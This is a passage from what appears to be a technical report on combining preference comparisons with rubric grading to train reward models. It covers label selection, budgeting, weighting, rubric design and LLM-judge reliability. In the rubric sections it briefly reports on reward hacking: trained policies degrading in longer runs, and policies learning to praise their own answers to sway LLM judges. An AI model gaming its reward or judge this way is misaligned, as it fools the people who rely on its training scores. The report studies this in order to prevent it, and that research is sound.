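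On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, people labelled 6% of the pairs, and accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, people labelled 7% of the pairs, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times that of random selection on the conversations and 5.3 times on the summaries.

Selection explains only part of this result, and it helped little until the selected examples had enough weight in training. Xu and colleagues also repeated the human labels in the training data and left out many doubtful pairs. Without these two steps, accuracy on the conversations after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

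The approach still misses errors when the reward model agrees with the cheap label. Xu and colleagues have people check less than 0.1% of the pairs where the two strongly agree. This is enough to discover that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but in a dataset of 20,000 pairs it means fewer than 20 checks, far too few to find rare dangerous answers.

### Predicted gain from a better label

Stakes, disagreement and uncertainty are indirect clues to what the developer wants to know, which is how much a better label would improve on the one already available. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this improvement for each pair. The paper studies how to divide a limited number of human labels among people with different tastes when a language model predicts everyone's remaining preferences.

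Let p be the small model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer, and let μ be the average prediction of three larger models. If μ is roughly right, the expected squared error of the small model's label is:

gain = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

A human label would remove this error, so the formula also estimates the gain from asking. Some example values show how it treats confident mistakes:

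| Small model's prediction | p | μ | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, and the larger models agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Completely unsure | 0.50 | any value | 0.25 |
| Confident, but the larger models disagree | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

An uncertainty rule would choose the middle case, but this formula gives almost three times as much priority to the confident prediction that conflicts with those of the larger models.

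Ding and colleagues multiply the gain by two weights. One reflects the developer's priorities, and the other favours people whose preferences the labels currently capture poorly. In one main setting, members of a chosen group count double. A person whose labels score 0.7, where 1 is perfect, gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone whose labels score 0.9. After each selection, the algorithm updates that person's score, which stops it from using every label on the same person.

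The developer could apply the weights to subjects instead of people, for example by counting medicine double. A prompt's priority would then depend on both how serious an error would be and how likely rubric grading is to correct it. A high-stakes prompt would get little priority if its preference label were already reliable.

With these weights, human labels on 20% of the pairs closed 75–86% of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels, measured by how well each policy predicted people's preferences. The method also beat random selection and a weighted uncertainty rule at the same budget. Both the people and their preferences were simulated. The estimate also depends on the larger models, so if they make the same mistake as the small model, μ is close to p and the formula predicts almost no gain.

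### How HyPER allocates human labels

HyPER, short for Hybrid Preference Router, estimates how well a reward model would perform after training on a particular mixture of labels. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, designed it to decide which preference examples to send to people and which to a language model. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with preference labels from both people and GPT-4.
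2. They made many mixtures of these labels, taking the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest. For each mixture, they counted how many of the human-labelled pairs had certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers.
3. They trained a reward model on each mixture and recorded its RewardBench score.
4. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the counts.
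5. To allocate labels in a dataset, HyPER simulates many possible divisions between people and the language model. The regression predicts a score for each, and HyPER picks the division with the highest prediction. It doesn't need to train a reward model on each candidate.
6. People label the pairs that this division assigns to them, and the language model labels the others.

A version with a single feature shows how the regression values an example. If n pairs with long prompts go to people, the formula is:

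predicted score = a + bn + cn²

Sending one more such pair to a person changes the prediction by b + c(2n + 1). If b is positive and c is negative, early human labels help, but each one helps less than the last, and eventually more labels lower the predicted score. The value of labelling one example therefore depends on how many similar examples people already label, which a rule that scores each example separately can't take into account.

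Reward models trained on HyPER's mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels, and gave 2–3% better results when used to pick the best of several answers. A reward model trained with human labels on about 37% of the pairs outperformed one trained on MultiPref's human labels alone. The researchers found similar patterns in other preference datasets.

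HyPER chose its mixtures for their predicted RewardBench scores, which may partly explain why the gain was larger on that benchmark than elsewhere.

Human labels helped most on examples with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. In *Hybrid preferences*, a post on the research institute Ai2's website, Miranda (2024) suggests that simple examples may not need a human label and that the most complex may be just as hard for people as for a language model. This is another reason not to rank examples by stakes or difficulty alone.

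HyPER routes examples between annotators, not between rubrics and comparisons, so its results don't show that 37% would be the right share for rubric grading, or that moderately complex prompts would benefit most from it. To adapt the method, a developer would need many pairs with both rubric grades and comparisons, and would have to train a reward model on each of many mixtures of the two. JudgmentBench includes both kinds of label, but for too few tasks (30).

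### What 60,000 minutes can buy

Besides choosing examples, a developer has to decide how many to grade. Suppose a project has 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, of annotators' time. JudgmentBench's median times provide assumed costs: 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 9.46 to grade both by rubric. If every pair gets a comparison and some also get rubric grades, the number of pairs is:

pairs = T / (c + f(g + w/m))

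Here T is the total time, c the time per comparison, f the share of pairs that annotators also grade, g the time to grade both answers, w the time to write a rubric, and m the number of pairs that share it. The value of w, 30 minutes, is purely an assumption. In the examples below, annotators grade 10% of pairs, except where the plan uses only one kind of label.

| Plan | Pairs compared | Pairs graded | Rubrics to write |
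|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 31,250 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubric grades only, rubrics already available | 0 | 6,340 | 0 |
| Both, rubrics already available | 20,900 | 2,090 | 0 |
| Both, one new rubric for each graded pair | 10,200 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Both, one new rubric for every 5 graded pairs | 17,300 | 1,730 | 350 |
| Both, one new rubric for every 25 graded pairs | 20,100 | 2,010 | 80 |

If rubrics already exist, grading a tenth of the pairs reduces the number of comparisons by about a third. If each graded pair needs its own rubric, writing the rubrics takes just over half of the total time and halves the number of pairs. Using each rubric for five pairs recovers most of that loss.

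Reuse on this scale is realistic, since JudgmentBench used 30 rubrics for 1,539 gradings, or about 51 each. But those rubrics were specific to one task. If a rubric fits only one prompt, using it for 25 pairs means that 2,010 graded pairs cover only 80 prompts. Writing one rubric per pair gives half as many grades but covers 1,020 prompts. Covering more prompts is probably better for finding unknown faults, while more grades per prompt are better for learning to distinguish answers to a few important questions. A shared rubric for a whole class of prompts, such as questions about drug interactions, could cover more prompts but would miss details specific to each one.

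Grading several answers to the same prompt also saves time. Grading four answers takes about 19 minutes and covers all six possible pairs. That is 3.2 minutes per pair instead of 9.46, although six overlapping pairs contain less information than six separate ones.

Selecting examples can use part of the budget. If a developer collected two comparisons for every pair to measure disagreement, the budget would cover about 12,500 pairs instead of 20,900, assuming ready-made rubrics. Taking the second comparison from an LLM judge, or collecting it for only a sample of pairs, would use less of the budget.

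All these totals are optimistic, because medians don't reflect unusually slow judgments. At the median speeds, JudgmentBench's 3,069 judgments would have taken about 170 hours. The lawyers spent 242 hours, even excluding the 56 longest records. At that pace, 60,000 minutes would produce about 30% fewer labels than the table shows.

The 10% share is only an illustration. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between cheap preferences and expensive labels. It assumes that the labels are correct, which rubric scores may not be, and it aims to estimate a statistical quantity, not to train a reward model. Under those assumptions, it shows that the estimate becomes unreliable as the share of labels approaches zero, if the labels contain information that preferences lack. This supports grading at least some examples with a rubric.

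They also show that some examples should get only a preference when the ratio of the price of both labels to the price of a preference alone is higher than the same ratio for the information gained. At the lawyers' speeds, comparing and grading a pair takes 11.38 minutes, 5.9 times as long as only comparing it. The best mixture therefore includes some examples with only comparisons if both labels add less than 5.9 times as much information as a comparison alone. If each graded pair also needs a new 30-minute rubric, the threshold rises to about 22. Dong and colleagues' method estimates these information gains from an initial batch with both labels, and an overlap sample could also be used to estimate them.

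### A random slice of routine examples

The overlap sample needs some routine examples to reveal any that the selection rule has misclassified. Without them, the developer may take the lack of known faults among routine examples as proof that the rule works. The developer should choose these examples at random, because a person asked to pick typical ones may overlook the same kinds of example as the rule.

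If 1% of routine pairs contain a serious fault that graders would recognise, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If graders find none, the true rate is probably below 1%. Grading 300 pairs with ready-made rubrics takes about 2,840 minutes, or nearly 5% of the example budget. A random sample mostly covers different prompts, so few prompt-specific rubrics could be reused. If every pair needed a new one, the work would take about 20% of the budget. A short general rubric that checks for false claims, dangerous advice and ignored instructions would take much less time, but it would miss subtler faults.

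### Correcting estimates with inverse-probability weights

Averaging all the grades from the critical examples and the random slice would make the dataset look more dangerous than it is, because critical examples make up a much larger share of the graded set than of the full dataset.

Suppose the 20,900 pairs include 1,790 critical pairs, all of which annotators grade, and 19,110 routine pairs, from which they grade 300 at random. They record a fault whenever the winner of the comparison falls below the rubric's pass mark. In this invented case, they find the following:

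| Group | All pairs | Graded | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,790 | 1,790 | 358 | 1 | 358 |
| Routine | 19,110 | 300 | 6 | 63.7 | 382 |
| Total | 20,900 | 2,090 | 364 | – | 740 |

The estimated fault rate is 3.5% (740/20,900) when each graded pair is weighted by the number of pairs it represents. Each critical pair was certain to be graded, so it represents only itself. Each routine pair had a 1.57% chance of selection, so each graded one represents about 64 routine pairs (1/0.0157). Without these weights, the average fault rate among graded pairs is 17.4%. More than half of all faulty pairs are probably routine, although annotators saw only six faulty routine pairs.

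The general formula, where N is the number of examples in the whole dataset, is:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum over graded examples of (result / probability of grading)

The estimate is correct on average, but it rests on only six faults. The 95% confidence interval for the routine fault rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 140 to 820 faulty pairs. Annotators have already graded every critical pair, so narrowing this range would require grading more routine pairs.

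The weights work only if every example has a known, nonzero probability of selection. If the developer always grades only the 2,000 highest-scoring examples, every other example has a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. One solution is to draw examples at random, with a higher probability for those that the selection rule ranks highly and a minimum probability for the rest. The developer has to record each probability when drawing the examples. If annotators can skip difficult examples, or an engineer adds some that look interesting, the recorded probabilities are no longer accurate.

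Dong and colleagues also require a minimum selection probability to avoid dividing by zero. They suggest a value such as 0.000001, but an example selected at that probability would have a weight of one million and could dominate the estimate. A minimum of 1% keeps every weight at 100 or below. If the developer selects all the graded examples uniformly at random, the weights are equal and a plain average is enough.

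The comparisons can make the estimate more precise. The developer uses the information available for every pair to predict what a grader would find, and averages those predictions over the whole dataset. The developer then uses the weighted graded examples to estimate the average error in these predictions, and adds a correction for it. Dong and colleagues also adjust the size of the correction so that poor predictions don't make the result worse than using the weighted grades alone.

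They tested it by measuring how hedging phrases such as "I think" relate to people's politeness ratings of online requests. For the same budget, their method gave narrower confidence intervals than human ratings alone. The intervals were narrowest when the chance of getting each kind of label depended on the example.

A developer can also use the random slice to test whether targeted selection is worth the effort. In the first round, they might choose half the examples for grading at random and half with the selection rule, train one reward model with each half, and test both models on a separate random sample. If the rule's half doesn't produce a better reward model, as Oh and colleagues' results suggest it may not, the developer can drop the rule and choose examples at random, except for those where the consequences of an error alone justify a rubric.

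## Writing and applying rubrics for the critical examples

Once the developer has chosen the critical examples, experts or a language model must write a rubric for each one. The writer drafts criteria, separates hard requirements from matters of quality, and sets the weights. After graders have applied the rubric to some answers, the writer revises any criteria that never distinguish one answer from another. Preference comparisons help with this revision because they show differences between answers that the criteria don't cover.

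### Drafting criteria from the prompt

A criterion should contain everything a grader needs to answer yes or no. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the example of "mentions the capital city of Canada", which a grader can apply only by knowing or looking up the capital. Adding "is Ottawa" supplies the missing fact. For the warfarin question from the first section, "warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding" is better than "gives safe advice about painkillers", which leaves the grader to work out what is safe. Each criterion should also test only one thing, and no two should penalise the same mistake.

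In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently write 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each prompt. The annotators didn't see any answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to one they already liked. They included requirements that the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly visitors. A senior reviewer then merged the two drafts, removed duplicates and contradictions, and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Requiring agreement is risky for a dangerous subject, because a criterion that only one expert thought of may describe a hazard that the other missed.

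### Hard requirements and weights

An answer must meet every hard requirement to be acceptable. Quality criteria measure how good an acceptable answer is. If the developer adds up all the points, an answer can make up for a dangerous fault by meeting other criteria. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question warns of bleeding, names paracetamol and suggests a heat pad, but says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days. Under the rubric in the first section, it scores 2.0/2.9 = 0.69, not far below the 0.76 of answer A, which advises against ibuprofen.

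One solution is to give a score of zero to any answer that misses a hard requirement, but if all the policy's answers to a prompt fail, training can't favour the one that came closest. Multiplying a failing answer's score by 0.2 instead avoids this. The dangerous answer then gets 0.14, while any answer that meets both hard requirements (the bleeding warning and not recommending ibuprofen) gets at least 0.66.

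The exact weights seem to matter less than which criteria the rubric includes. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on different versions of the same model-written rubrics and tested them on HealthBench:

| Rubric version | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without Pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

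A seemingly identical setup with all criteria scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The researchers suggest that Pitfall criteria made no difference because models struggle to predict the most common or serious errors, a task that often takes expert knowledge. Developers can also learn the weights from data instead of setting them by hand.

Writers need to check that the wording of a negative criterion matches its weight. Two example rubrics from the same paper each include a Pitfall with a weight of −1. In the medical rubric, a "yes" means that the answer has the fault, so the deduction makes sense. In the science rubric, a "yes" means that the answer avoids the fault, so a grader who followed it literally would deduct a point for avoiding it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reuses this dataset, but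 treats every Pitfall as a fault to avoid and gives it a positive weight.

### Separate verdicts or one overall mark

Many graders give only a yes or no on each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) explains that a graded scale needs extra design work and leaves more to the grader's judgment. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion. This reduces halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore faults outside the criterion, take words such as "exactly" and "at least" literally, and count a prohibition as met only if the prohibited element is completely absent.

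The judge can instead give one overall mark for the whole rubric, which beat the weighted sum in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the overall mark scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one whose judge had no rubric. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt worked less well than prompt-specific rubrics because the list missed what each prompt required.

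The success of the overall mark seems to conflict with *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which found that judges are more accurate when they decide criteria one at a time than all together. The problem with summing the criterion scores may therefore be the fixed weights. A judge that reads the whole answer can recognise that recommending ibuprofen defeats the purpose of a bleeding warning, but a sum still awards the points for the warning.

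Critical examples need a separate verdict on each requirement, so that the developer knows which one an answer missed. The developer could also ask for an overall mark on each answer that meets the hard requirements, which takes one more call. No known experiment tests this combination.

### Criteria that never distinguish answers

If a share p of answers meets a criterion, the chance that it separates two randomly chosen answers is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when half the answers meet it, 18% when 90% do, and 2% when 99% do. The drafting instructions in *Chasing the Tail* accordingly recommend, as a rule of thumb, that a model should fail about half the criteria.

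In some kinds of reinforcement learning, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect. Gunjal and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same points to every answer in the group leaves those relative scores unchanged.

Many rubrics contain criteria that rarely distinguish one answer from another, as JudgmentBench showed. *CDRRM* reports that most rubrics in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria. Randomly removing up to three criteria from each rubric and retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

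A developer can safely drop a quality criterion that every answer meets, but should keep a hard requirement even when every answer meets it. Even if the current policy never recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, a later version might.

### Criteria from existing comparisons

A developer who already has preference comparisons can use them to find more useful criteria. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt, two answers and a label showing which one annotators preferred. The model writes a rubric that explains the preference, with hard rules for explicit demands in the prompt and principles for general qualities such as sound reasoning. The model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the label.

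This method's hard rules are narrower than the hard requirements above. The user who asked about ibuprofen didn't ask for a warning about bleeding, so the method would class the warning as a principle.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and the other to use them to compare answers. Together, the models averaged 68.5 on reward model benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best 7-billion-parameter model the researchers tested. A majority vote of five verdicts raised the average to 71.2.

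A flawed rubric can still reproduce the label. In the warfarin example, answer A is better and names no painkiller, while answer B mentions paracetamol. A rubric with the single criterion "does not name another painkiller" would correctly pick A and pass the filter, even though it penalises the most useful part of B. The filter would also discard a rubric that correctly favoured A if annotators had mistakenly preferred B.

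*CDRRM* adds a step before the model writes the rubric. The model analyses each answer on the aspects that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and must support each observation with the relevant instruction and a passage from the answer. Another model call turns the differences between the answers into a short rubric, which then goes through the same kind of label check. For a judge based on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on three reward model benchmarks was 76.4% with no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the extra analysis. Training the rubric writer on 1,000 examples worked almost as well as training it on 12,000 (85.6% and 86.0%). These results concern judging pairs, so they don't show that the rubrics would train a better policy.

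One of the paper's examples shows the risk of writing criteria after seeing the answers. A user asks for an executive summary of a company. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long, heavily formatted report that stops mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric prefers the report. The generated rubric corrects this by requiring a complete summary, but it also forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request. The formatting rule helps pick the right answer here, but would penalise many good summaries.

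Rubric writers would limit this risk by writing hard requirements from the prompt alone and using comparisons to suggest quality criteria. They should then test each new criterion on answers they didn't use to write it.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

A rubric can separate poor answers from good ones and still give the best answers equal scores. *Chasing the Tail* argues that these ties do most of the damage in training. In theory, reinforcement learning changes the probability of each answer as follows:

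new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β controls how close the policy must stay to its starting point. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The top-scoring tenth of answers then receives 63% of the probability, while the bottom half receives less than 1%. The order within the bottom half hardly matters, because the trained policy almost never gives those answers.

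The researchers derive a formula for the true quality of the trained policy's answers when the reward model ranks some of them wrongly. Quality here means an answer's rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so the average before training is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Reward model's ranking | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.900 |
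| Worst half in reverse order | 0.898 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.595 |

Dangerous answers still matter. The calculation for the worst half covers only cases where the reward model confuses bad answers with each other. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer one of its highest scores, training makes that answer much more likely. The important errors are therefore those among the answers it scores highest, whether or not those answers are excellent.

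To separate the best answers, the researchers collect 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. A language model scores them with a draft rubric, takes the top two and looks for a difference that the rubric misses. It then adds or revises criteria and repeats the process with the new top two. In one medical case, two answers were tied until the model added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

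The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the diverse version, which used several strong models.

| Training method | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
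| Draft rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |
| Imitating great answers, without a rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |

Comparing better answers produced better rubrics for training. But on general and health prompts, training the model to imitate great answers worked better than training it with the draft rubric, and almost as well as training it with a rubric refined using one pair of great answers. Most of the rubrics' advantage over imitation on these prompts came from repeated refinement.

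The refined rubrics also identified the better of two strong answers more often, with accuracy rising from 40.3% to 49.2% after refinement with four great pairs. These figures count ties as errors, so a rubric can score below 50% without being worse than guessing. In longer training runs, policies trained with the draft rubrics improved and then quickly got worse, a sign of reward hacking. Refinement with diverse pairs delayed this decline.

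GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates may have favoured rubrics that matched its own preferences. But scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, from 0.300 with the draft rubric to 0.351 with the four diverse pairs.

### Adding criteria during training

A policy can develop faults that nobody anticipated when writing its rubric. For example, some policies learn to praise their own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant", and LLM judges often accept such claims. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that looks for missing criteria throughout training.

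At each training step, the current policy and a comparison policy answer the same prompts. The comparison policy is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Each prompt has eight pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The system removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the rubric before scoring the answers and updating the policy.

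The researchers also prove that the error missing criteria cause in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. The proof assumes that the existing criteria and weights are right, so adding a mistaken criterion could make the update worse.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 general prompts. The first results column shows scores on new prompts with human-written rubrics, and the other columns show win rates on two general benchmarks. The last row uses the policy from the previous step for comparison.

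| Reward during training | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without a rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed, model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Fixed, human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

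Looking for new criteria by comparing two answers was more useful than examining one answer at a time, especially on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Compared with fixed human rubrics, the method raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore reflect longer answers. In a separate run on 1,864 expert prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

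The model that proposes criteria must base them on differences between the answers, not on its own knowledge. If every answer omits the bleeding risk, the comparison won't reveal the omission, so an expert still has to write the hard requirements for critical examples. The developer also needs a fixed rubric to measure progress, because scores from a changing rubric aren't comparable over time. Rezaei and colleagues used a fixed rubric in their tests.

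### How reliably LLM judges decide single criteria

Even a good rubric gives a misleading score if the judge applies it wrongly. Pan and colleagues tested LLM judges on 3,486 criteria about whether an answer followed instructions. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the answers met and its accuracy on criteria they missed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easier criteria | Harder criteria |
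|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |

Accuracy in everyday use should be higher, because the study excluded criteria on which four judges agreed at the start. The reference labels also came mostly from language models and matched human verdicts in only 85% of a sample, so some judgments counted as errors may be correct. Still, GPT-4o, which is widely used as a judge, did little better than guessing on the harder criteria.

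These models are no longer the strongest available. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes newer judges such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It finds that cheaper, faster alternatives to LLM judges are wrong on the same cases, so using one kind to check the other may miss the errors they share.

LLM judges are less accurate on expert subjects. Rezaei and colleagues compared LLM judges with people on 500 general and 500 expert prompts, using a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of met and unmet criteria. The judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics.

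A small model's internal activations can be a much better basis for grading than its written verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether an answer meets a criterion. On science rubrics, the written verdicts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect. A probe on the same model scored 0.835, higher than the 0.609 scored by the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter model.

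The small probe also produced a better policy, which had a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy rewarded using the larger model's written verdicts. The probe used less than a tenth of the judging time. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, so both could contain the same mistakes. In a check of 100 answers to more general prompts, people agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

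Small error rates add up when an answer must meet several requirements. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of met requirements and its errors are independent, it will reject 23% of answers that meet all five requirements in a rubric. For critical examples, a person should check a sample of both failures and passes, because a false pass could reward a dangerous answer.

### Where expert-written and generated rubrics differ

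On the 1,147 answer pairs in *RubricBench*, judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the answer people preferred only about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. The generated rubrics covered explicit instructions well but often missed requirements the user hadn't stated. *RubricBench* uses pairs chosen for their difficulty, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

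Training results show a less consistent difference between human-written and model-written rubrics. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, the human-written ones did better on seven of nine measures, though some of those measures used human-written rubrics. The HealthBench results in the first section showed almost no difference when the model could read a reference answer while writing the rubric.

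Access to the right information may explain this. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter rubric writer with GPT-4o, giving neither model reference answers, the trained policy's score rose from 31.9% to 34.2%, a smaller gain than from adding a reference answer. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train rubric writers, but a model still needs information about a hazard to include it in a rubric.

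For each critical prompt, an expert could write a short reference answer and the hard requirements, then have a model draft the quality criteria. The expert should check the draft against both the prompt and the reference answer, because the model is likely to miss any hazard the reference answer leaves out.

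## Using rubric results to collect better preference data

If experts grade a tenth of the pairs by rubric, the reward model still learns mostly from the other nine-tenths, which have only comparison labels. Rubric grades can improve these cheaper labels too. When annotators keep choosing answers that fail the same criterion, the developer can rewrite their instructions or give them a short checklist to use before they compare. The developer can also collect more pairs that differ on that criterion, correct or drop suspect labels, and ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer and why.

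Researchers have measured the effects of choosing pairs by rubric and of relabelling, though in settings that differ from a hybrid design. Experiments also support using preference strength in training. Large annotation projects already use detailed instructions, checklists and written reasons, which shows that these are practical but not how much they improve the labels.

### When annotators prefer a longer, less accurate answer

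Suppose a developer is collecting comparisons of answers to questions about medicines, and has told annotators to choose the more helpful and complete answer. An overlap sample of 600 pairs also gets rubric grades. One criterion requires that an answer contain no wrong dose, drug interaction or time limit. In 200 of these invented pairs, exactly one answer meets it:

| Length of the accurate answer | Pairs | Annotators chose the accurate answer |
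|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer than the other | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Within 10% of the other | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| More than 10% shorter than the other | 70 | 28 (40%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 139 (70%) |

The overall figure of 70% looks like ordinary annotator noise, but the breakdown shows a strong preference for length. The Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate of its size. If being accurate adds a to an answer's score and being longer adds b, then:

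accurate answer longer: sigmoid(a + b) = 0.90, so a + b = 2.20

accurate answer shorter: sigmoid(a − b) = 0.40, so a − b = −0.41

This gives a = 0.90 and b = 1.30, so length counts for more than accuracy. A reward model that learned these weights would usually score a long answer with a wrong dose higher than a short, correct one.

Annotators chose the longer, inaccurate answer in 42 pairs, but the rubric may be wrong about some of them, so the developer asks a pharmacist to review them. In 33, the pharmacist agrees with the rubric, so the developer needs to change the annotators' instruction. In five, the grader misread the answer, so the developer needs to regrade them. In the remaining four, the error is trivial and the shorter answer leaves out a more important warning, so the developer needs to revise the rubric.

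### Revising the instruction

The new instruction could read:

> Check both answers for errors in doses, interactions or time limits. If only one contains an error that could change what the reader does, choose the other, even if it covers less. Otherwise, choose the more helpful answer. Ignore length unless the answers are tied, and then choose the shorter.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators similar rules when collecting 40,476 preferences for the chip maker NVIDIA. They told annotators to consider the impact of an answer's errors instead of counting them. In their example, a question about who won football's Euro 2024, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England and gets both details right. They also said that length should rarely affect the choice, and that the shorter answer should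 win a tie.

These rules weren't enough to remove the effect of length. Wang and colleagues' reward model for English picked the better of two concise answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was long. The accuracy of a model trained on pairs in other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, although its annotators were given the same rules about length. The rules may still have helped, but the researchers didn't test this by training a model on labels collected without them.

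A developer should look for such problems early. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers preferences in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches are for calibration, and the developer often has to discard more of their data than of later batches. If experts grade an overlap sample from the first batch, the developer can revise the instruction before most of the data arrives. The developer should record which version of the instruction the annotator followed for each label, because labels from before and after a change may conflict.

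### A short checklist before the comparison

An annotator who knows that accuracy comes first may still miss a wrong dose. A checklist can help by making the annotator look for it. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness before choosing between the answers. The annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing information or a contradiction, and could use a search engine to check facts.

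This amounts to a general rubric for every pair. Annotators also had to explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, which is far too much work for routine examples in a hybrid design. A developer could instead ask annotators three or four yes/no questions about faults they have tended to miss. For the medicines project, these would cover doses, interactions and time limits.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their ratings and boxes improved the preferences. A general checklist may not help much, since a rubric added little in *MENLO* when LLM judges already had two answers to compare. A checklist of faults that annotators are known to miss might help more.

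### Length-matched pairs and a check of the new instruction

Annotators can express a preference for accuracy only if the answers they compare differ in accuracy. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the ways a dataset's answers differ its "measurable preferences", and show that these depend on how the developer generates the answers. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

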